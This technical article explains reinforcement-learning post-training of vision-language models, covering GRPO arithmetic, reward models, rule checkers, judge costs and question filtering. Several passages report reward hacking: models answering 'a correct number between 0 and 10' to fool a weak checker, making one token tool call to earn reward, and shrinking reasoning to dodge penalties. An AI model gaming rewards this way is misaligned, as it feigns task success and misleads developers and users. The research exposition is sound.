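# Reinforcement-learning post-training of large vision-language models: what it costs, and why the trained model can behave differently at inference

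## What reinforcement-learning post-training does to a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images or video as input. Developers first pretrain it on very large collections of text and images, then post-train it in a series of shorter stages that turn a general text predictor into a model that follows instructions and solves problems. Reinforcement learning (RL) is often the last of these stages. The model writes answers to questions about images, a reward function scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Critics complain that RL takes a great deal of computation and that it optimises the model under conditions that differ from those in which the model is used.

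### From image to answer

A typical VLM has three parts, according to *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). A vision encoder $\mathcal{E}_v$ turns an image $I$ into a sequence of vectors, $X = \mathcal{E}_v(I)$, which represent small square patches of the image. A projector $\mathcal{P}$ maps those vectors to the dimension of the language model's word embeddings, $Z = \mathcal{P}(X)$. The language model then processes the projected vectors, called visual tokens, together with the question. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, visual tokens enter the language model's context the same way as any other token's embedding, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

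The number of visual tokens depends on the model. Google's Gemma 3 divides an 896×896-pixel image into 4,096 patches and averages neighbouring ones until 256 tokens remain, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). In Qwen2.5-VL, the number varies with the size of the image. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes resizing each side of the image to a multiple of 28 pixels, cutting the image into 14×14-pixel patches and merging every four adjacent patches into one token. Each token therefore covers a 28×28 square, so the same 896×896 image takes 1,024 tokens and a 1,120×840 page takes 1,200, while the accompanying text question may take twenty.

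Most of a VLM's weights are in the language model. In an extreme case, from *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), a trained projector of 50 million parameters connects a vision encoder of 400 million to a frozen language model of 743 billion. Most developers train the encoder and the language model together, but the imbalance is common, so RL on a whole VLM mostly adjusts the language model.

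From the image and the question the language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it and repeats. Engineers call the first pass over the whole prompt prefill and the token-by-token writing that follows decode. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MIRL*, write the probability of a complete answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, given image $I$ and question $q$, as a product:

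$$\pi_\theta(y \mid I, q) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid I, q)\;\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid I, q, y_1)\,\cdots\,\pi_\theta(y_T \mid I, q, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and each factor is the probability of token $t$ given the image, the question and all earlier tokens, written $y_{<t}$. RL researchers call this distribution over answers the policy. To generate an answer, the software can draw each token at random in proportion to its probability, or take the most probable token every time, which is greedy decoding. The image only conditions these probabilities, so if the software masks the visual tokens, the model still produces a fluent answer from the text alone. This fallback is the model's language prior.

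### Copying answers and scoring them

Before RL, developers nearly always apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect questions with good answers and raise the probability of each answer, token by token. For a given answer $y^*$ the objective is

$$J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid I, q, y^*_{<t})$$

In supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the correct text so far, which never includes its own mistakes. RL instead trains on whole answers that the model has written. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes supervised fine-tuning as updating the model per token toward a specific response, and RL as updating it on complete responses to favour better ones. RL also gives negative feedback by making answers with poor scores less likely.

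Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RL are closely related. In *S-GRPO*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) show that a common RL objective reduces, to first order, to the SFT loss when the given answer replaces the sampled ones, its reward is fixed at 1 and the penalty for drift is removed. In practice, RL still differs from SFT because the model writes the answers it is trained on, and those answers can be penalized.

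The standard RL objective is expected reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(I,q,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of RL training, usually after SFT. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over answers the policy generates, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for the answer divided by the reference model's. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

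The KL penalty exists because rewards are imperfect. Without it, the policy may drift toward poor or unnatural text that a learned reward model scores highly, which *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) calls reward hacking. Several recent VLM recipes still omit the penalty. The online RL stage of *InternVL3.5* (2025) has no reference-model constraint, and Zhang and colleagues also disabled the KL term. The textbook formula is therefore not a reliable description of what constrains a particular model, and anyone judging a training run has to check its settings.

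### One step of GRPO

The most common algorithms for this objective descend from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward at each token. GRPO drops that network. It samples several answers to the same question and uses their average score as the estimate.

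Suppose the image is a bar chart, the question is in which year sales peaked, and the known answer is 2019. The software keeps a snapshot of the current weights, called the old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and samples a group of $G = 8$ answers from it, each with its own written reasoning. Each sampled answer is called a rollout, as is the phase in which the model produces them. A rule then extracts the final answer from each rollout and gives the rollout a reward of 1 if that answer matches 2019 and 0 otherwise. In this example, two of the eight rollouts receive a reward of 1.

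The next quantity is the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout scored than its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, with squared deviations averaged over all eight rollouts, is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Two times 1.73 balances six times 0.58, so the values sum to zero across the group.

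The same arithmetic for other groups of eight shows how the signal changes with difficulty.

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout | Without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 and −0.125 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 and −0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 and −0.50 |
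| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 and −0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score | 0 |

The rows for 0 and 8 matter in practice. A group in which every rollout fails has no contrast to learn from, and Yan and colleagues describe training stalling in specialised visual domains where the starting model almost never produces a valid answer. Lambert explains that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions whose rollouts are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division, which weakens the signal from hard questions where a single rollout succeeds.

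GRPO then gives every token in a rollout that rollout's advantage. This is crude because every token in two wrong rollouts gets −0.58, even if one misread the bars and the other read them correctly but made a mistake when comparing two years. Zhang and colleagues consider this a particular weakness for VLMs because the score doesn't distinguish perception errors from reasoning errors.

The optimiser then changes the weights. For token $t$ of rollout $i$ it computes the ratio between the token's probability under the weights being trained and its probability under the snapshot:

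$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid I, q, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid I, q, y_{i,<t})}$$

It maximises the following quantity, which it averages first over the tokens of each rollout and then over the group, minus $\beta$ times the KL term where a recipe keeps one:

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)$$

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.30. If the token belongs to a correct rollout, the objective increases with the token's probability until it reaches 0.36. Above 0.36, the clipped expression is the smaller one and doesn't change with the weights, so the gradient for that token is zero. If the token belongs to a wrong rollout, the gradient lowers its probability only until it reaches 0.24. Clipping never blocks the correction of a probability that has moved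 in the wrong direction. For example, if other updates have lowered the probability of a token in a correct rollout to 0.20, the unclipped expression applies and the gradient still raises it.

These limits apply only once the weights have moved. At the first gradient step after sampling, the policy and the snapshot are identical, every ratio should equal 1 and the clip has nothing to do. The run in *DeepSeekMath* made just one update per round of sampling, with 64 rollouts per question. It also kept a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.04 and a per-token estimate of the divergence:

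$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

This is zero where the two models agree and about 0.19 where the policy has doubled a token's probability. Multiplying the second value by 0.04 gives a penalty of less than 0.01. That is small beside an advantage of 1.73, although the penalty applies to both right and wrong rollouts.

After each update, the software samples new rollouts from the changed policy and repeats the cycle. Newer algorithms change parts of the update step but keep its overall structure. For example, group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which the InternVL3.5 team used, computes one ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token.

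### Where the reward comes from

In the chart example a known answer settled the score. Many requests have no such answer, for instance a request to describe a photograph helpfully, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) arose for cases like these. Lambert sets out three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect human judgements of which of two answers is better and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the policy against that reward model with RL. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same pairs but skips both the reward model and the RL. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ it minimises

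$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the policy, relative to the reference model, shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. Lambert does not count DPO as an RL algorithm, but it addresses the same preference problem as RLHF and often appears beside it in surveys of alignment methods.

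A verifiable reward comes from a rule instead of a learned judge, and RL with such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The usual rule, as in the chart example, checks whether the extracted answer exactly matches the known one. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team limited the reasoning stage of its RL to tasks that a rule or a code executor could check, including mathematics, visual puzzles and locating objects in an image. A later general stage combined rules with scores from other models acting as judges, because strict matching can reject a valid open-ended answer for its wording. A rule is harder to exploit than a reward model, but it checks only what its author wrote into it, so a rollout that guesses 2019 gets the same reward of 1 as one that reads the chart.

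### The charge against RL alignment

Jiang, Ni and colleagues (2026) write in the abstract of *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models at Test Time* that RL-based alignment is often resource-intensive and suffers from "mismatches between training objectives and inference-time distributions". They use these two problems to motivate a method that leaves the weights unchanged and uses computation at inference instead. They did not measure the resources RL training requires. Their introduction also groups DPO with RLHF and RLVR as computationally intensive, but standard DPO generates no rollouts during training, so its compute requirements are very different.

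Whether reinforcement-learning post-training is expensive is a single question that can be answered by measuring the memory and time each training step takes. The claim of a mismatch between training and inference is less precise. Jiang and colleagues mention reasoning that drifts away from the visual evidence, and new or unforeseen inputs, but their phrase could describe at least four gaps with different causes.

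The policy learns whatever raises the reward, which may not be what the developers wanted. The Qwen team ran into this problem when it trained models to inspect images with tools. Early versions made a single tool call regardless of what the task required, because that was enough to earn the rewards for a correct answer and coherent reasoning.

The sampler that generates rollouts and the trainer that computes gradients can assign different probabilities to the same token, because their numerical routines differ or because the sampler uses slightly outdated weights. This mismatch comes purely from software, and it makes the ratio $\rho$, which should start at exactly 1, start at a different value.

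A third gap arises when developers deploy the model with a different sampling procedure from the one that training optimised for. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained on sampled rollouts but reported accuracy under greedy decoding. In the chart example, two of the eight randomly sampled rollouts gave the right year, 2019. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so with the same weights it may give 2019 every time or never.

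Users' images and questions can differ from those in the training set. For example, a model trained on clean, computer-drawn bar charts may be given photographs of creased printouts, but the GRPO objective includes only images sampled during training.

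## Choosing a reward and paying for it

The RL objective takes the reward $r(I,q,y)$ as given, so developers have to build it separately. In published VLM projects, the reward comes from a reward model trained on human preferences, a rule that checks the answer, or another model acting as judge. Collecting human preferences takes annotators' time before training starts. Rules cost almost nothing to run but take engineering work, and a judge model adds a cost for every rollout.

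### Human preferences

Early VLM projects collected few comparisons. The survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025) lists 10,000 examples for LLaVA-RLHF and 1,400 for RLHF-V. Annotators for LLaVA-RLHF chose the better of two answers written by a model. Both projects targeted hallucination, in which a model describes things that are not in the image. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) released 120,000 human-annotated comparison pairs in *MM-RLHF*, covering images, video and safety. The answers come from several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

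At one minute per comparison, 1,400 comparisons take about 23 hours and 120,000 take 2,000 hours. At five minutes each, which is plausible for video, the larger set takes 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person.

People cannot score rollouts as fast as training produces them. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Failure Cascades*, trained VLMs on questions about medical images and asked a medical student to check some of the scoring. The student marked the reasoning in only 100 of 600 sampled answers, because marking all of it would have cost too much. One pass through their training data produces about 107,000 answers.

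Developers therefore fit a reward model to the comparisons once and use it to score the rollouts. The MM-RLHF reward model writes a critique before giving a score, which makes the score easier to inspect but takes more computation than outputting a number alone. MM-RLHF reports that training the open VLM LLaVA-OneVision-7B on the paper's data improved conversational ability by 19.5% and safety by 60%. The training also used a new algorithm that weights each pair by its reward signal, so the extra annotation may not account for the whole gain.

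A reward model also goes out of date, because it learned from answers that existed at the time of annotation and the policy keeps changing. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Vision-SR1* that the growing gap between the fixed reward signal and the changing policy can lead to reward hacking.

### Rules that check the answer

A rule takes almost no computation to run, so most of the effort goes into writing and testing it. For a general VLM, the GLM-V team at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University wrote separate checkers for mathematics, charts, text recognition, object location, video and other domains (*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking*, 2025). Whether two strings should count as a match can depend on the domain. For example, "43" and "43.0" are the same answer to a maths problem but different transcriptions of a printed label.

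For text recognition, the edit distance between the transcription and the true text is divided by the length of the longer one, and the reward is one minus the result. A transcription of a ten-character serial number with one wrong character earns 0.9. For object location, the reward is the fraction of boxes that overlap the correct ones by more than a set threshold. Numerical chart answers are allowed a tolerance, but years must match exactly, because a 1% tolerance around 2019 would accept every year from 1999 to 2039.

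The checker also has to find the final answer in the policy's output. The GLM-V team tried using a language model for this, but it made mistakes on varied questions and on answers that looped or ran very long. The team then required the policy to put its final answer between two special marker tokens and checked only the text between them. It recommends unit tests for each domain's checker, based on the kinds of output the policy produces in that domain.

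Even this system uses a language model to check some answers. For general visual questions and spatial reasoning, the checker looks for an exact match and calls a language model if there is none. For physics answers with units, it calls the language model directly. A developer who wants the low running cost of rules has to restrict training to questions with short, unambiguous answers.

### Paying another model to judge

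A judge can accept different wordings of a correct answer, and it can also mark the reasoning. Jung and colleagues paid for a judge only to mark the reasoning. They score the answer with a formula that combines word overlap with a similarity score from a biomedical language model. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, marks each sentence of the reasoning as valid if it agrees with a reference explanation or contributes to the correct answer.

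The training set has 13,381 questions with eight rollouts each, so one epoch needs 107,048 judge calls, each covering all the sentences in one rollout. For training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the judge bill was $192.96 with GRPO and $201.74 with GDPO, a variant that normalises different rewards separately. It was $215.48 with the team's own method, MRPO, which gives the largest penalties to early reasoning errors. All three methods make the same number of calls, but MRPO costs about 12% more than GRPO because its rollouts are longer.

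In the GRPO run, the judge processed 234.3 million input tokens and generated 73.0 million output tokens. Each call averaged about 2,190 tokens in and 680 out, and cost 0.18 cents. The run took 110 hours and 25 minutes on eight A100 GPUs, or 883 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the GPUs would cost about $1,770, nine times the judge bill. The judge bill grows in proportion to the number of rollouts, so at the same price per call, 47,000 questions with 16 rollouts each would cost about $1,360. The bill also excludes the reference explanations, which the team took from an existing medical dataset. In a field without such a dataset, someone would have to write them.

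Li and colleagues argue that an API judge soon hits rate limits and can more than double training time. The medical run averaged only 16 calls a minute, although calls come in bursts after each round of sampling. A judge on local hardware avoids rate limits but occupies at least one GPU that could otherwise train the policy.

Jung and colleagues also compared GPT-5-mini with judges that developers can run themselves. The table gives average accuracy on eight medical benchmarks after training with MRPO.

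| Judge used in training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before RL) | 23.36 | 26.83 |
| Med-PRM, which receives no image | 23.16 | 24.34 |
| MedGemma-27B | 25.49 | 28.26 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 25.75 | 28.06 |
| GPT-5-mini | 26.79 | 29.09 |

As a judge, the better of the two large open models produced 70% of the gain that GPT-5-mini did on the first policy and 63% on the second. Training with Med-PRM, a specialised scorer of medical reasoning, left both policies worse than before, so a poor judge wastes the money spent on GPUs as well as the money spent on judging.

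The gap of about one point between the best open judge and GPT-5-mini is less certain. The team ran each configuration once, and GPT-5-mini also marked the answers in the final evaluation, which could favour a policy trained on its marks. MRPO still beat GRPO on all four policies tested when GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.5 Haiku marked the answers instead, but that check did not cover the comparison between training judges.

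GPT-5-mini, the judge, agreed with the medical student on 84.8% of 355 reasoning steps. Because only one person marked the steps, it is hard to know how many of the disagreements were the judge's mistakes.

### How reward hacking shows up

RL tends to expose mistakes in a reward because it samples many answers and reinforces whichever ones score well. The GLM-V team saw this in pilot experiments after more than 500 training iterations with a badly designed checker. The model answered "a correct number between 0 and 10" when asked to count objects, and "a velocity very close to the speed of light" when asked for a speed in a relativity problem. Some of the language-model judges gave these answers high rewards.

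The team also published training curves from a run with checkers of uneven quality. The checker for questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) was carefully tuned, but those for general single-image and multi-image questions were weak. On the single-image questions, the reward rose without any real improvement in accuracy. On the multi-image questions, the model learned shortcuts that repeatedly exploited the checker. After step 150, the STEM reward stopped growing, even though its checker was sound. Scores on three STEM-related benchmarks, MMMU, MathVista and AI2D, fell sharply.

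Damage can spread like this because the same weights answer every type of question, so an update that makes vague answers more likely in one domain can affect the others. The GLM-V team concludes that any weak checker can collapse a whole run. The curves support a narrower conclusion, because two checkers were weak at once and their effects can't be separated. The team also cites research in which random or imperfect rewards still helped. A developer mixing domains still has good reason to test every checker before the run starts, including those for small parts of the data.

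A policy can also hack its reward while improving its benchmark score. Jung and colleagues tested CAPO, a method that subtracts a fixed penalty for each invalid reasoning step. The policy learned to write fewer steps, eventually averaging only 1.4. Its accuracy on Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 24.68, below MRPO's 26.79 but above the untrained model's 23.36. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the collapse in step count, so it is worth plotting answer length beside the reward and reading some of the highest-scoring rollouts.

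### A correct answer from a misread image

A checker that works as intended can still reward a mistake, because it compares only the final answer. In the sales chart example, if the model misreads every bar in a rollout but correctly guesses 2019, GRPO reinforces the false description along with the answer.

Over many rollouts, some of these errors average out. Let $a$ be the chance of a correct final answer after an accurate reading, and $b$ the chance after a misreading. Accurate readings receive $a-b$ more reward on average. With four answer options, random guessing gives $b = 0.25$. If weak reasoning limits $a$ to 0.5, the advantage of reading the image correctly is only 0.25. If the model can usually get the right answer from its language prior without the image, $b$ approaches $a$ and the reward does little to reinforce accurate reading. This is one reason to convert multiple-choice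 questions to a fill-in-the-blank format, as the GLM-V team did to remove the noise from random guessing.

Li and colleagues estimated how often such answers occur. They asked models to describe the image before reasoning, then gave only the description and question to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They counted a language shortcut when the model that wrote the description had answered correctly but Gemini could not. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on answer rewards, shortcuts ranged from 3.9% of questions on a test of number sense to 12.7% on MathVerse, a visual maths benchmark. These figures probably include some answers that were not guesses, because the model could still use details in the image that it had left out of its description.

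### Testing the link between reward and perception

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, examined how this weak link affects the gains from RL. They tested four VLMs, from Qwen3-VL-2B to Gemma-3-27B, on 200 questions from each of 17 benchmarks. For every question a model got wrong, they tried to repair either its perception or its reasoning.

To repair perception, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna each described the image without seeing the question. The original model then retried the questions it had failed, using a description both with and without the image. Its perceptual headroom is the share of those questions it now answered correctly. In one case, Qwen3-VL-4B had read the crossing of two lines on an economics graph as 500. It chose the right answer when given a description that put the crossing at 400.

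To measure reasoning headroom, Yang and colleagues repaired the reasoning by having the original model describe the image and a stronger model answer from that description. They counted a repair only if the stronger model could also answer from the image itself. The method relies on descriptions preserving what a model has perceived. In a check that supported this assumption, models lost only 0.1 to 3.4 points on average when they answered from their own descriptions instead of the image.

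Better perception fixed 43% to 48% of failures, depending on the model, and better reasoning fixed 33% to 43%. These groups overlap because some failures could be fixed either way. A benchmark's name did not reliably indicate which ability limited a model's performance. On MathVista, which tests mathematical reasoning with images, all four models had more to gain from better perception than from better reasoning.

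RL gains were smaller on benchmarks with more perceptual headroom and larger where reasoning accounted for more of the repairable failures. This fits an explanation that Yang and colleagues credit to earlier controlled studies, that rewards are only weakly coupled to perception. They present the pattern as a trend across benchmarks and do not use it to predict results on individual tasks. Some of the measurements rest on few failures. For example, a model that scores 92% on 200 questions leaves only 16 to repair.

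Their proposed remedy works on attention, the weights that determine how much each visual token contributes to the next output token. An answer reward changes these weights only indirectly, through the probabilities of the words. Group-relative attention distillation (GRAD) adds a direct signal. In each group it selects the rollout with the highest reward, or the shortest one if several tie, and averages that rollout's attention over the image. It then pulls the attention of below-average rollouts towards this pattern, with more force on those with worse advantages. The loss becomes

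$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRAD}}$$

with $\lambda = 1$ in the main experiments. The team trained two models on 47,000 questions with eight rollouts per question. PerceptionBench, shown separately below, tests fine visual detail and is one of the seven benchmarks in the average.

| Training | 2B average | 2B PerceptionBench | 4B average | 4B PerceptionBench |
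|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 44.0 | 22.7 | 54.6 | 24.8 |
| GRPO | 46.5 | 21.3 | 57.0 | 25.7 |
| Vision-SR1 | 47.9 | 23.7 | 58.2 | 29.1 |
| GRAD | 49.4 | 24.4 | 59.5 | 27.9 |

Ordinary GRPO raised the 2B model's average by 2.5 points but lowered its PerceptionBench score. GRAD raised both, and its averages for the two models were 2.9 and 2.5 points higher than GRPO's. These results come from a single random seed, and the method is sensitive to its settings. Changing $\lambda$ to 0.2 reduced the 2B average to 47.9, and changing it to 5 reduced the average to 47.0. Copying a random rollout instead of the best one reduced it to 45.5, below GRPO's average.

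GRAD still depends on the answer reward to choose which rollout to copy. In the sales chart example, if the shorter of the two correct rollouts is the lucky guess, GRAD pulls the six wrong rollouts towards its attention pattern. The result with random rollouts suggests that the highest-scoring rollout is usually a useful target, but GRAD doesn't separately check whether that rollout attended to the right part of the image.

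### What a perception reward adds to the bill

Other methods score the description itself. In their MIRL method, Zhang and colleagues measure how much each description token depends on the image:

$$H(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}) - H(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t})$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's prediction for the next token. The score is high when the image makes the prediction much more certain. On MathVista, accuracy rose from about 32% for descriptions with the lowest scores to 80% for those with the highest. But the score measures how much the prediction depends on the image, so a confident misreading can also score well. Zhang and colleagues found that using the score as a reward mainly stabilised training and did not directly improve accuracy on its own.

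MIRL gained more from using the score to decide which rollouts to continue. It generates ten initial candidates, keeps the six whose descriptions score highest and produces two complete rollouts from each. The resulting model averaged 70.22% on six benchmarks, against 69.76% for DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with 16 complete rollouts per question. MIRL used 25% fewer complete rollouts but only about 14% less computation, because the discarded candidates and the scoring also require computation.

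Vision-SR1, a method by Li and colleagues, has the model check its own perception during training. The model first writes a description of the image, its reasoning and an answer. It then answers the question again using only the description, without the image. If the second answer is correct, the description earns a reward. This requires no outside judge, but a description that simply states a guessed answer can also earn the reward.

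Vision-SR1 raised the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 48.8, compared with 47.1 when the model was trained on the same data with answer rewards alone. For the 7B version, the scores were 52.2 and 50.7. Yang and colleagues found similar gains over GRPO, of 1.4 and 1.2 points, when they trained the newer Qwen3-VL models with Vision-SR1, which makes the improvement more credible. There is less evidence that Vision-SR1 reduces language shortcuts. On the 7B model, the shortcut rate rose on three of seven benchmarks, fell on three and stayed the same on one.

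The second pass also takes time. For 20 steps with a 7B model on eight GPUs, Li and colleagues report 10.5 hours for GRPO and 13 hours for Vision-SR1. They describe the overhead as 10–15% in one place and roughly 20% in another, but the reported hours work out to 24%. At that rate, their full 200-step run would take 25 extra hours, or 200 GPU-hours. At the $2 rate assumed earlier, the self-reward would cost $400, about twice the GPT-5-mini bill in the medical GRPO run. The comparison is rough because the two runs differ in data and models, but it suggests that avoiding an external judge does not necessarily make a reward cheaper.

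## Selecting the training questions

RL needs far fewer questions than supervised fine-tuning. But the model learns nothing from a question when all its answers earn the same score, so even a good question can be useless for a particular model.

### How much data each stage uses

*InternVL3.5* gives figures for three training stages of one model family. The RL training has an offline stage, which uses existing answers, and an online stage, which samples new ones.

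| Stage | Training data |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 56 million samples, or 130 billion tokens |
| Offline RL | about 200,000 preference pairs |
| Online RL | about 70,000 questions |

Fine-tuning used 800 samples for every online RL question. *LoopVL* (Qian, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap for a small VLM, with 16.81 billion tokens for fine-tuning and 6 million for RL. The gap is smaller in *MMVistaReason* (2026), a visual reasoning recipe with 528,000 samples for fine-tuning and 63,000 for RL.

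A fine-tuning sample gives the model one answer to copy, so developers need many samples to cover many tasks. RL mostly changes how often the model gives answers it can already produce, and the model writes a new group of answers each time a question comes up. A small set of questions can therefore improve the model considerably. In *Shuffle-R1*, Zhu, Guan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with ordinary GRPO on 2,100 geometry questions from the Geometry3K dataset. Accuracy on the dataset's test questions rose from 25.79% to 42.64%.

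The token count of a question set is a poor measure of the compute needed for training, because it leaves out the answers the model generates. If each LoopVL question took 600 tokens including the image, a set of 6 million tokens would contain 10,000 questions. Generating eight 1,000-token answers to each question would add 80 million tokens, about 13 times the size of the question set.

That is still less than 1% of LoopVL's fine-tuning tokens, but each token takes more GPU time. Fine-tuning processes all the tokens of a known answer in parallel. In RL, the policy generates each answer token by token, and the trainer then processes it again to compute gradients. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* reports that rollouts took up most of the training time.

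### Groups with nothing to compare

When all eight answers in a group are right, or all eight are wrong, GRPO gives each answer an advantage of zero. A KL penalty can still move the weights, but the reward contributes nothing to the update.

Suppose the policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$. The software samples the answers independently, so all eight are right with probability $p^8$ and all eight are wrong with probability $(1-p)^8$. The chance of a wasted group is

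$$p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) derives the same two terms for a group of any size $G$. The table shows the chance of a wasted group for three values of $G$.

| Success probability $p$ | 4 answers | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.8% | below 0.01% |
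| 0.9 | 66% | 43% | 19% |

Larger groups waste fewer questions but require more answers per useful group. At $p = 0.05$, increasing the group size from eight answers to 16 raises the share of useful groups from 34% to 56%. However, the policy generates about 29 answers for every useful group, compared with 24 at the smaller size.

The formula applies to one question at a time, and using it with a model's average accuracy understates the waste because most datasets mix very easy questions with very hard ones. *SCOPD* (2026) describes a GRPO run on a VLM with four answers per question. In over half the groups all four answers were correct, and about a third had both correct and incorrect answers. If half the answers in those mixed groups were correct, average accuracy was about 67%, and the formula would give 21% waste, whereas about two-thirds of the groups were actually wasted.

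That run took about 30 hours on four GPUs and did not improve accuracy, only how often the model followed the required answer format. *SCOPD* attributes this to the lack of mixed groups, which is plausible, but each update also used only four questions, so the gradients would have been noisy even if every group had been mixed.

A bad prompt can also make questions look too hard, so it is worth checking the prompt before discarding them. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a text-only model with about a billion parameters solved 0.08% of a set of grade-school maths problems. At that rate, a run of 6,400 groups of eight would contain about 40 useful ones. A prompt with three worked examples raised the success rate to 18.3%, enough for about 80% of groups to be useful.

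### Filtering by difficulty

The InternVL3.5 team kept questions with a measured accuracy between 0.2 and 0.8 for online RL. At either limit, 17% of groups of eight are wasted, and fewer are wasted in between. *Act Wisely* (2026) samples eight answers per question and keeps any question with both successes and failures. *S1-VL* (2026), a model for scientific reasoning, uses ten attempts and keeps questions with a pass rate below 0.4, which leaves 20,000 for RL.

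Measuring the model's accuracy on each candidate question can require generating more answers than the training it is meant to save. Eight answers to each of 200,000 candidate questions make 1.6 million answers, while one pass of training over 70,000 selected questions, with eight answers each, needs only 560,000. The InternVL3.5 team avoided most of this extra generation by calculating each question's accuracy from the sampled answers already included in its offline RL dataset, MMPR-v1.2.

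Offline training changes the model after the answers are saved, so the policy that starts online RL is not the one that produced them. A question's difficulty also depends on the size of the model. *InternVL3.5* describes one filtered set for a model family ranging from 1B to 241B parameters, whereas *MMVistaReason* has separate RL subsets for its 4B and 9B models.

Eight answers give only a rough estimate of a question's difficulty. A question with a true success rate of 10% has a 19% chance of getting at least two correct answers and so passing a 0.2 threshold. A question with a true rate of exactly 20% has a 50% chance of getting fewer than two and being dropped. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) tested such estimates on maths questions with a text-only model. It used two datasets, taking from each 50 questions that the model had answered correctly once in eight attempts,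 and sampled 128 answers to each question. The success rate over those 128 answers was below one in eight for 24 questions from one dataset and 15 from the other.

Even a rough filter on the questions can help. *Skywork R1V2* (2025), which describes a VLM trained for reasoning, reports that filtering in advance improved training efficiency by more than 10% early in the run.

### Choosing among the answers

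Zhu and colleagues also select after scoring the answers. The first of their two techniques, pairwise trajectory sampling, has the policy write 16 answers to each question. It then ranks them by advantage and pairs the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. It keeps the top four of the eight pairs, so the trainer computes gradients for only half the answers.

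Suppose two of the 16 answers are right. Each right answer then has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. The first two pairs each contain one right and one wrong answer, and the other six each contain two wrong ones. Selection keeps two right answers and six wrong ones, which raises the share of right answers from one-eighth to one-quarter.

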